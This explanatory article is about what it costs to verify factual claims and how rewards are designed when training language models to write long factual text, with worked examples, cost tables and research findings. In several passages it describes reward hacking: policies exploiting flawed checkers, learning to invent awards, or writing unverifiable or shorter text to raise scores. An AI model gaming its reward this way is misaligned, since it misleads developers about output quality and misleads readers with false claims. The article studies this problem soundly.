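# Verification cost and reward design for open-ended text generation

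## Background: rewards, reward models and factual claims

Verification cost is the money, time or computation it takes to decide, at a stated error rate, whether a claim is true or a text is correct. It matters in training large language models because developers improve these models by scoring samples of their output, and a person or program has to produce the scores. Scoring a sum or a computer program takes little work. Carefully checking open-ended factual text, such as a biography or a report, takes far more work than writing it did, so developers train on a substitute score that is easier to produce, and choosing that substitute is called reward design.

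Suppose a model writes a one-page biography of a little-known chemist that makes 20 factual claims, 16 of them true. The page reads well, and nothing in the text shows which four claims are false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia and found errors of this kind even in those from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that uses a search engine. One biography dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, three years late. Another called the baseball player Eric Hacker a league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week.

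Such errors are usually called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". Checking takes more work because the errors are plausible. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they got three plausible titles, each with a year, and all of them were wrong. A reader can catch hallucinations that contradict the prompt by rereading it, but has to consult other sources to catch those that contradict facts about the world, such as the chemist's four false claims. Biographies are especially prone to hallucination because they consist largely of arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there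 exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong immediately after that training.

### Claims, precision and recall

Whole sentences are poor units for checking because one sentence can contain several claims. "Born in Leeds in 1931, she studied chemistry at Durham" contains four claims, about her birthplace, birth year, subject and university, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into single-proposition statements that a checker can judge separately, called atomic facts or atomic claims in this literature.

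Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that are true or supported by the evidence. For the chemist's biography it is 16/20, or 0.8. Some papers report the complement, here 0.2, as the hallucination rate.

A claim can be true without being supported by the evidence used to check it. The *FActScore* annotators marked a film credit for the actress Julia Faye as unsupported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it. The choice of evidence can also change a precision score substantially. On a standard set of 183 biography prompts, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured a precision of 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with Google results as the evidence. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, used Wikipedia passages for the same model and the same 183 names, and got 8.0%. Because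 a precision score depends on both the text and the evidence, it is risky to compare scores from different checkers.

Factual recall is the share of the relevant true facts that the response states. If a reference list for the chemist contains 40 facts and the 16 true claims match 16 of them, recall is 0.4. Raising precision can lower recall. A biography that kept only four of its true claims would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Min and colleagues measured only precision and acknowledged that a model can raise its score by writing less.

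Recall is the harder of the two to measure because somebody has to decide which facts belong on the list. Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically. They retrieve documents on the topic, have a language model extract the atomic facts, rate each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance and on salience, and keep the highest-ranked facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, object that many questions have no fixed list. For example, two people asked which dishes use a given ingredient can name entirely different dishes and answer equally well. The chemist's biographer also has some choice over which facts to include.

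### How a model learns from a score

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses given a prompt. In each training step, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and a scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, called the reward. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the rollouts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

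The most common way to do this at present is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four biographies of the chemist, each with 20 claims, and the reward is factual precision. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.112.

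| Biography | True claims | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | +0.15 | +1.34 |
| B | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| C | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| D | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

Biography B, from the start of this section, has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces B's four false claims as strongly as its 16 true ones. Training begins to separate true claims from false ones only over many groups, as false claims turn up more often in low-scoring rollouts.

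Dividing by the standard deviation means that a small difference caused by the checker's error can change the model as much as a large real difference. For example, rewards of 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72 would produce exactly the same four advantages as the rewards in the table. Some versions of GRPO, including the one that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran with four rollouts per prompt, drop the division. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

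Left alone, this loop can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers have usually held it back with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence. Take β = 0.04. A biography that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model gives up 0.04 × ln 10, or about 0.09 of reward, a little less than two true claims in 20 are worth. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain the purpose: without a restraint the policy may exploit the weaknesses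 of an imperfect reward instead of improving.

There is some evidence that the KL penalty works as intended. In experiments for *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lowering β let the policy drift further from its starting point, and more drift typically went with lower average scores across the full set of benchmarks. Use of the penalty has since become less strict. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better results without it, while *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls removing it often unwise, because it helps prevent incoherent output. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes large runs without a penalty, but these trained models to reason, and one used rule-based rewards, where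 the score is close to the goal. They are weak evidence for factual writing, where the score is a less direct measure of the goal. The same paper notes that the penalty limits how much damage a faulty reward can do but does not fix the reward.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, supplies the score. Annotators choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, developers fit the reward model to predict those choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's predictions. Liu and colleagues say this method is attractive because people find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one. A cheaper variant uses another language model to compare the responses. A reward model needs no reference answer, so it can score a poem or a conversation as easily as the answer to an arithmetic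 problem.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3*, replaces the reward model with a program. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the answer key. In *Tulu 3*, a match earned 10 points and anything else earned nothing. For code, a program runs the response against a test suite. However, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that RLVR applies only where answers can be verified, and the *Tulu 3* training set contained only mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program could test.

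Developers combine the two. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based checkers for science questions, and a learned reward model for tasks that have no check.

### Errors in the check, and what training does with them

A verifier is any procedure, human or automatic, that returns a verdict on a claim or a response. Both the answer-key program and an annotator with Wikipedia open are verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a verifier's two kinds of error in the standard way. A false positive accepts something wrong, and a false negative rejects something right. Even checking against an answer key can produce false negatives. For example, a program that compares strings of characters rejects "0.5" if the key has "1/2".

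Suppose a verifier accepts 15 of the chemist's 16 true claims and one of the four false ones. Its false-negative rate is 1/16, about 6%, and its false-positive rate is 1/4. It accepts 16 of the 20 claims in total, so it reports a precision of 0.8. This is the correct precision even though two of the verdicts are wrong, so a developer who looked only at the total would not notice the errors.

Whether such errors do harm depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which mostly slow learning down, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. In one controlled experiment they review, researchers deliberately made an arithmetic checker accept wrong responses that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of its first answers right, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. For the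 chemist's biography, the equivalent flaw might be a verifier that accepts any award it can't find evidence against, which would teach the policy to make up awards.

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the quality the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without raising that quality. Liu and colleagues explain that this can happen even when a proxy is accurate on average over the responses developers tested it on, because optimization favors responses that the proxy overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the test. Reward hacking doesn't require any intent to cheat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping the outputs with high scores is enough to make a rare scoring error common.

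Factual precision is a proxy even when every verdict is correct. The four-claim version of the chemist's biography scores 1.0, higher than Biography A's 0.9, though it leaves out 14 true facts that A contains. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train models for precision tended to produce shorter and less detailed answers.

### Why long factual text fits neither scheme

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a reference answer to check responses against, but a biography has no single correct answer. Two accurate biographies of the same chemist may share almost no sentences. A reference list of facts doesn't solve the problem, because a claim missing from the list may still be true. The remaining option is to check every claim against evidence, and the next section discusses the verification cost.

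RLHF can easily score a biography, but the score records a preference. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a public collection of human judgements, of two answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One response was just "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a polite sentence about checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred it. The label doesn't record whether the annotator chose it for the name or for the politeness. An annotator could easily know who the president is, but most won't know the birth year and early employers of an obscure chemist. Unless they look these up, they will choose between Biography A and Biography D by how the two texts read.

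Asking a strong language model to judge the facts unaided doesn't solve the problem either, because the judge is also prone to hallucination, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues observe. Giving the judge documents to consult helps, and makes it more like a verifier. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind, which is given only if a model finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved web pages. The paper still describes this reward as a proxy for factual correctness. A false claim receives the full reward if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it.

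## What it costs to check a factual text

The definition of verification cost includes an error rate because the cost of checking means little without one. For example, someone who labels all 20 claims in the chemist's biography true without checking them spends nothing and is right about 16 of them.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured the price and error rate of several automatic checkers. Each checker had to decide whether the scientific literature supported each of 621 claims. The claims were sentences from long, AI-written research reports, and the researchers had altered some of the sentences to make them false. GPT-Researcher and SmolAgents are general-purpose research agents that the team adapted for checking, while DeepFact-Eval is the team's own checker. All the checkers in the table ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1.

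| Checker | Cost per claim | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | 69.1% |
| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | $0.28 | 68.3% |
| SmolAgents | $0.62 | 68.8% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | $0.21 | 76.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | $0.30 | 77.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $1.16 | 83.4% |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 59%. Older tools that judge from the snippets on a search-results page cost almost nothing and did no better. Spending more doesn't always improve accuracy, as the two GPT-Researcher rows show. It does with DeepFact-Eval, but checking claims one at a time costs five and a half times as much as checking them ten at a time, and only cuts the error rate from 23.7% to 16.6%. If these figures held for the chemist's biography, where only four of the 20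 claims are false, the cheaper check would cost $4.20 and get about five verdicts wrong, while the more expensive one would cost $23.20 and get about three wrong.

Human checkers also make mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in fields where they had published, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims were false, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table. In three more rounds, the specialists reviewed the verdicts and evidence of progressively stronger AI checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. The extra rounds took about half as much expert time as the original check.

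### The steps of a check

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides checking and correcting a text into eight steps. A reward needs only a score, not a corrected text, so training requires just five steps: extracting the claims, working out what their words refer to, finding evidence, judging each claim against it, and settling disagreements between judges.

Extraction can take very little computation. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2025) describes a program that cuts a text at punctuation and common words, using 0.2% of the computing time the models spent writing the text. The program was designed for measuring a model's confidence in each piece, and its pieces, which average about six tokens, are good enough for that but hard to look up. A language model can instead write out every claim as a full statement, but this means producing the whole text again in another form,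 which Dentan and colleagues estimate takes at least as much computation as the original writing.

Each statement also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "It does not have a king", an example from *Factcheck-Bench*, without knowing that "it" is Canada. The ambiguity is harder to notice when two people share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had language models write biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One model's biography of Dick Hanley gave the birth year of a swimmer and the death date of an American football coach. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so a checker that takes the claims one by one gives the biography a perfect score, even though it describes a man who never existed. To catch this error, the checker has to work out which claims a reader would take to be about the same person and check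 all of them against that person's page.

Finding evidence is usually the part of checking that takes the most work. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese collection of checked claims. A program searched the web for each claim and kept up to ten pages from approved sites, 10,011 different pages in all. Annotators cited 667 of them, or one in 15. The six language models tested also made more errors when they had to find the evidence. Given the passage that settled each claim, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When they had to pick out the relevant page from the candidates, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71.

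Judging a claim is quick and inexpensive when the right source is supplied. For *MUCH*, Dentan and colleagues provided the relevant Wikipedia page and had two models label about 34,000 claims each for roughly $50 in total, or less than a tenth of a cent per label. Their human annotators, working from the same pages, checked about 350 claims an hour. The annotators of *JSFactCheckBench*, who had to look through several candidate pages, checked about 20 an hour. Part of the difference is that the pieces in *MUCH* are short, but most of it is probably the time it takes to find the right passage.

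Resolving disagreements adds a last round of work. In *Factcheck-Bench*, annotators worked in pairs, discussed their differences and called in a third person if they couldn't agree. Dentan and colleagues avoided this work by discarding every answer on which their two models disagreed about any claim, which removed about a quarter of the answers. That is reasonable for a test set, but in training it would leave about a quarter of the rollouts without a reward, probably the ones with the most doubtful claims.

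Put together, the cost of checking a text with n claims is roughly

C = E + n × (S + kJ + dD)

where E is the cost of extracting the claims and resolving their references, S the cost of finding evidence for one claim, J the cost of one verdict, k the number of verdicts per claim, d the share of claims on which the verdicts conflict, and D the cost of settling one conflict. E grows with the length of the text, and everything in the brackets recurs for every claim. Some checkers pay for length twice. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context before checking a claim, so a report twice as long has twice as many claims and twice as much to read for each. Checking related claims together saves money because they can share the reading and the searches.

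Writing a claim costs much less than checking it. The sentence "In 1974 she won the Tilden Prize" adds about ten tokens to the chemist's biography, whether or not she won it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) price Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $15 per million output tokens, so those ten tokens cost 0.015 cents. They price one web search at 2.5 cents, enough to write more than 160 such sentences.

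### Checking by machine

*VEX-Bench* also compares the costs of writing and checking whole articles. Seven language models wrote news-style articles, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search checked them. The average article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. This is close to the ratio in Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more effort than producing it. Search fees made up 11.46 cents of the checking cost, nearly two thirds. The agent's tokens cost the other 6.40 cents, so even with free searches, checking would have cost over four times as much as writing.

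The ratio of checking cost to writing cost varies widely with the model that wrote the article. Articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.34 cents each to write and 3.6 times as much to check, while those by Grok 4.1 Fast cost 0.13 cents to write and 169 times as much to check. The cost of checking varied much less, from 15 to 22 cents across all seven models. Grok's high ratio therefore mostly reflects its low writing cost and is little evidence that its articles were unusually hard to check.

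These articles were deliberately false, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a model's honest attempt at a biography. A search for an invented event may find nothing and lead to another search, and the estimate includes the price of searches that return nothing. An honest text probably has more claims that a single page can confirm. But the check was fairly light. At 2.5 cents each, 11.46 cents buys fewer than five searches, far too few to look up the chemist's 20 claims one at a time. The cost table also doesn't pair its prices with an error rate, so 17.86 cents is only one of the two parts of a verification cost as the term is used here.

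### Checking by people

In 2023, when Wang, Reddy and colleagues built *Factcheck-Bench*, an annotator without special software needed about an hour and a half to check a 120-word response and more than four hours for a 400-word one, especially on unfamiliar events. The ten annotators ranged from master's students to professors, and all were familiar with fact-checking. The team then built a tool that proposed the claims to check and fetched five passages of evidence for each. With it, a response of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes, but for a third of the claims the passages were inconclusive and the annotators had to search by hand.

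More recently, Niwa and colleagues paid a professional annotation company about $7.50 per claim to check language model answers for JSFactCheckBench. They had collected 170 answers from eleven models to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and split them into 1,913 claims, an average of 11.3 per answer.

According to the paper's appendix, the $7.50 paid for three independent annotations of the same claim. Each cost $2.50 and took about three minutes, or roughly $50 per hour of work. A program had already extracted the claims and gathered the candidate pages, so the price corresponds to kJ in the formula above, with k = 3 and J = $2.50, and excludes E and S. To keep the work short, Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files, since documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much to read, and the annotators went through the pages in order and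 stopped as soon as they could decide. Three minutes per claim is close to the earlier figure from *Factcheck-Bench*, where a typical response had seven claims and took 15 to 30 minutes with the tool.

Even with this spending, annotators marked 29.2% of the claims "not enough information". Only two of the 1,913 claims had no candidate page, so the annotators nearly always had pages to read, but those pages didn't settle the claim. The guidelines give the example of a claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994. A developer still has to decide how to score such claims. If they count as false, the policy loses reward for stating true but obscure facts. If they count as true or are left out of the score, the policy can gain by making claims that nobody can check.

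Claims from specialist reports are even harder to verify. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues write that verifying one can take hours. Experts spent over 400 hours on their collection of 944 claims, an average of about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds in which AI checkers did much of the searching.

### The bill for a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model for factual precision with human verdicts as the reward. A modest run might use 4,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 32,000 texts. At 11.3 claims per text and $7.50 per claim, checking all 361,600 claims would cost about $2.7 million for a single pass through the prompts. The work would take over 54,000 hours, or about 27 people working full-time for a year, and the checkers would leave about 105,000 of the claims undecided.

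| Way of checking | Price | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators per claim, pages supplied | $7.50 per claim | $2,712,000 |
| One annotator per claim, pages supplied | $2.50 per claim | $904,000 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $1.16 per claim | $419,000 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | $0.21 per claim | $76,000 |
| The *VEX-Bench* agent | 17.86 cents per text | $5,700 |

At the average price in *VEX-Bench*, writing all 32,000 texts would cost about $460.

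The rows are not directly comparable, because each price comes from a different kind of text and comes with a different error rate. The total also depends on how many claims are repeated. Eight biographies of the same chemist will share many claims, and a developer who recognized the duplicates could pay to check each claim only once. If half the claims were repeats, the top figure would fall to about $1.4 million. A second pass would still produce new claims, because the policy will have changed by then and will write different texts.

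Delay is as much of an obstacle as money. The policy can't take its next training step until the rewards for the current one arrive, and human verdicts might take days. Developers who train on claim-level verdicts have therefore turned to automatic checkers, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did with a faster version of VeriScore. A large laboratory could afford about $76,000, but at the accuracy in the *DeepFact* test, nearly a quarter of the verdicts behind the reward would be wrong.

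### Falling AI prices

Falling AI prices could soon make these bills unimportant. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, the $419,000 check in the table would cost about $32,000 next year and $2,500 the year after.

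The rate calls for some caution because the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves checking a text against sources. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also finds a much slower fall using a different method. Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market and adjusts them for capability. On Zhu's measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, though it did not fall in the last months of that period. Zhu did not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but says the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's method seems more relevant here, because a developer can choose the cheapest adequate checker.

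Even a 13-fold fall in price applies only to the cost of using a model. The table below projects the cost of checking the average *VEX-Bench* article one year ahead, assuming the price of a search stays constant. All costs are in cents.

| Assumption | Writing | Checking: tokens | Checking: searches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in *VEX-Bench* | 1.45 | 6.40 | 11.46 | 12 |
| Model costs fall by 40% | 0.87 | 3.84 | 11.46 | 18 |
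| Model costs fall 13-fold | 0.11 | 0.49 | 11.46 | 107 |
| Writing falls 4.7-fold, checking 75-fold | 0.31 | 0.09 | 11.46 | 37 |

A 13-fold fall cuts the cost of checking by only a third, from 17.86 to about 12 cents. The cost of writing falls by the full factor of 13, so checking becomes more expensive relative to writing.

The last row allows the prices of generation and checking to fall at different rates. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to write a fluent biography for years, while careful checking with search is more recent, so the price of checking tokens may well fall faster. In this case, which is the most favorable to the objection, checking would cost less than writing if searches were free.

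It is hard to say whether searches will get cheaper. The 2.5 cents is one company's list price, and a large developer could negotiate a lower one or search a stored copy of Wikipedia for almost nothing. But a smaller collection leaves more true claims without support, so checking against it would produce more errors.

Cheaper models won't help when the evidence isn't public. The chemist's early employers, for example, may appear only in a personnel file. It is unclear how much of the 29.2% in JSFactCheckBench is of this kind. A wider search would probably settle some of those claims, since the annotators saw at most ten pages from approved sites and no PDFs. But 19 of the 94 responses in *Factcheck-Bench* contained claims that its annotators couldn't settle even after searching by hand.

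Falling token prices won't make an hour of a specialist's work cheaper, but a developer may need fewer hours. In *DeepFact*, 621 test claims needed an expert's attention in the original check, compared with 182 in the last round of review. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 83.4% to 87.2%, and GPT-5 is already more than a year old. The developer still needs experts to find out how often the checker is wrong, because that takes claims with trustworthy answers. Their work is closer to a fixed cost than a cost per rollout, though the developer would have to repeat some of it as the policy's writing changes.

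A developer also needs a more accurate checker as the policy improves. If the policy gets 80 claims in 100 right, a checker that errs on five in 100 can still separate good texts from bad ones fairly well. Once the policy gets 98 right, the same checker makes five mistakes for every two false claims in the text. The developer then has to pay for a lower error rate, and a fall in the price of checking at the old rate helps little.

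## When checking is harder than writing

In *VEX-Bench*, checking an article cost about 12 times as much as writing it. Many other tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of doing various tasks with the effort of checking them. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An essay full of factual statements may take longer to check than to write. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this diet is good for people in general.

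Wei illustrates the essay with Brandolini's law, which the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated in 2013. The law is about refuting nonsense, which is slightly different from scoring a rollout. Someone who refutes a falsehood already knows which statement to attack, while a checker has to check the true claims as well to find the false ones. In the chemist's biography, that means 20 checks to find four errors, or five checks per error. By this measure, the asymmetry grows as models improve. If 98 claims in 100 were true, each error would take 50 checks to find.

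The effort also varies from claim to claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats verification cost as a property of the claim, not of the task, and measures it in logic puzzles by the smallest number of clues needed to refute a wrong answer. Some of the false claims about the chemist would be easy to refute. If the biography gives her birth year as 1931 and two lines later has her retiring in 1929, a reader can spot the error without looking anything up. Negative claims are at the other extreme. No single document could confirm that "she never worked in industry", though one old payslip could refute it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes the same difficulty in mathematics, where it is hard to know whether you have looked long enough to say that a problem has no solution.

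### Preparing the check in advance

Wei points out that work done beforehand can make checking much easier. Once someone has written the answer key for a mathematics contest, or a good set of tests for a programming problem, every later answer is quick to check. This suits reinforcement learning, where one prompt produces many rollouts. The preparation can also be cheap. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports a cost of about $21 for having a small language model generate reference answers, key points and similar material for a training set.

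Preparation helps less if a question has many right answers. Wei says a list of famous players would help with checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but many answers would still take work to check. A biography presents the same problem, with 20 claims to check instead of one.

Language models are also bad at writing the lists. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were much better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the list, and that their most common mistake was leaving out correct items. Models that reviewed the lists caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The team then used model-written lists as answer keys for training rewards. On a task where the keys were nearly complete, the trained models were 1.9 percentage points less accurate than with a perfect key. On a task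 about synonyms, the loss was 18.5 points, though this figure is less certain because the dictionary it relies on also leaves out some synonyms.

The models in these experiments wrote each key without reasoning first. When stronger models could reason first, the gap closed wherever a short rule defined the right answers, such as "words with a double letter". No short rule defines the facts about a chemist, so a model-written list of them would probably still be incomplete.

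### Verifier's law

According to Wei's verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one meets all five, and Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this kind by guessing and checking. The table compares this packing problem with the chemist's biography.

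| Condition | Packing 11 hexagons | The chemist's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Mostly, for each claim. No, for the choice of facts |
| Fast: a check takes a few seconds | Yes | No. A person needs about three minutes per claim, even with the pages supplied |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes for automatic checkers, hardly for experts |
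| Low noise: the verdict closely follows quality | Yes | No. DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and checking claims singly, got one verdict in six wrong |
| Continuous reward: answers are easy to rank | Yes, by size | Yes, by precision: 16 true claims in 20 beat 14 |

The biography meets the last condition surprisingly well. Wei notes that most benchmarks fail it because their answers are either right or wrong. But ranking biographies by precision can still favor one with very few claims. The conditions can also conflict. For example, checking ten claims at a time made DeepFact-Eval cheaper but its verdicts noisier.

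This is useful as a checklist but harder to assess as a law, since Wei gives no unit for verifiability or ease of training. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because a record with few hard-to-verify tasks can't show how much more slowly AI would have learned them. A broad reading of the law also has an obvious exception, since language models learned to write fluent biographies by predicting the next word of existing text, with no verifier. The law is more convincing for training after this imitation stage, when a developer wants the biographies to be more accurate than the model's first attempts.

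### Costly, subjective, slow and undecidable

A task can be hard to verify for several unrelated reasons, and spending more money only helps with some of them.

Some checks are hard only because they take so much work. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that has to extract one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Anyone can find the right number by opening the file, but checking every number means doing the whole job again. A developer with a bigger budget can check more of them.

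Whether a poem is beautiful is subjective, so careful readers will disagree about it however much time they have. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that different annotators therefore give the same poem different rewards, which adds noise to training in proportion to their disagreement. Using more annotators makes the average reward steadier, but it still measures their opinions.

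Checking the claim in Wei's diet example requires a good trial, which takes years, and adding staff would not shorten it. People would largely agree on the result, but a developer who needs a reward this week has to use a prediction of it instead.

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No procedure can answer it correctly for every program, however much computation it uses. Many individual programs are still easy to judge. For example, a program with no loops or recursion will certainly stop.

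Most of the chemist's biography can be checked, but doing so takes a lot of work. It might also contain a subjective phrase, such as "her most elegant work", or factual claims for which the last record burned decades ago. No amount of work will settle those factual claims, although they aren't undecidable in the mathematical sense.

### Plausible text and true text

Wei's comparison between a sudoku and an essay is not quite fair, because it sets a correct solution against an essay that nobody has checked. Anybody can fill a sudoku grid in a minute if the digits don't have to be correct. If the essay has to be true, the writer must establish the facts, and that may take as long as checking them.

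*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about formal grammars. Producing a grammatical sentence by applying rules at random is trivial, but producing one with a required meaning can be as hard as analyzing it, or harder. The difference, according to the paper, is that the person analyzing a sentence cannot choose which sentence to analyze. Similarly, a biographer can avoid a difficult subject, but the checker has to check whatever the biographer included.

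Made-up but reasonable numbers show how much depends on the writer. Suppose that finding a source for one claim takes ten minutes, and that comparing the claim with the source and writing the claim down take one minute each. The table gives the minutes for a biography with 20 claims, checked by someone who doesn't know the subject.

| Writer | Writing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 20 | 220 |
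| Looks up each fact separately | 220 | 220 |
| Knows the subject | 20 | 220 |
| Copies one reliable source and names it | 30 | 20 |
| Copies one reliable source without naming it | 30 | 30 to 220 |

The writer who guesses saves 200 minutes by skipping the research, but the resulting text, however plausible, is unlikely to be true. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any verifier can serve as a generator, since one can propose candidates and test each in turn. But this can take many checks. Kalai and colleagues point out that every person has 364 wrong birthdays for each right one. Someone who tried the dates one by one would need about 183 checks on average to find the chemist's birthday, while looking it up takes one search.

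A writer who knows the subject complicates the distinction between plausible and true text, because true text can then also take much less time to write than to check. A retired colleague of the chemist could write down 20 true claims in 20 minutes, and a stranger would still need 220 minutes to check them. The colleague did spend time learning these facts, but years ago. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* says that language models likewise write without apparent effort because the work was done earlier, in training. A language model is like the colleague for well-documented facts and like the guesser for the rest, and it can switch between the two in the middle of a sentence.

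Copying a source takes the least total effort to write and check, provided the writer names the source. The checker can then skip the search, which takes the most effort. But the check is only as good as the source, and a checker who has to find out whether the source is reliable has to search after all.

For reward design, the relevant comparison is between the effort of checking a text and the effort of producing one that is plausible but not necessarily correct. The policy only has to generate plausible text to produce a rollout, whether or not its claims are true, and the developer has to check it either way.

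### Is verification easier than generation in general?

Many people who think about AI safety start from the intuition that checking is easier than writing. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, stated this strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky doubted that people could verify an AI's contributions to AI safety research. Christiano thought this was probably wrong, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He cited practical experience and said that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument.

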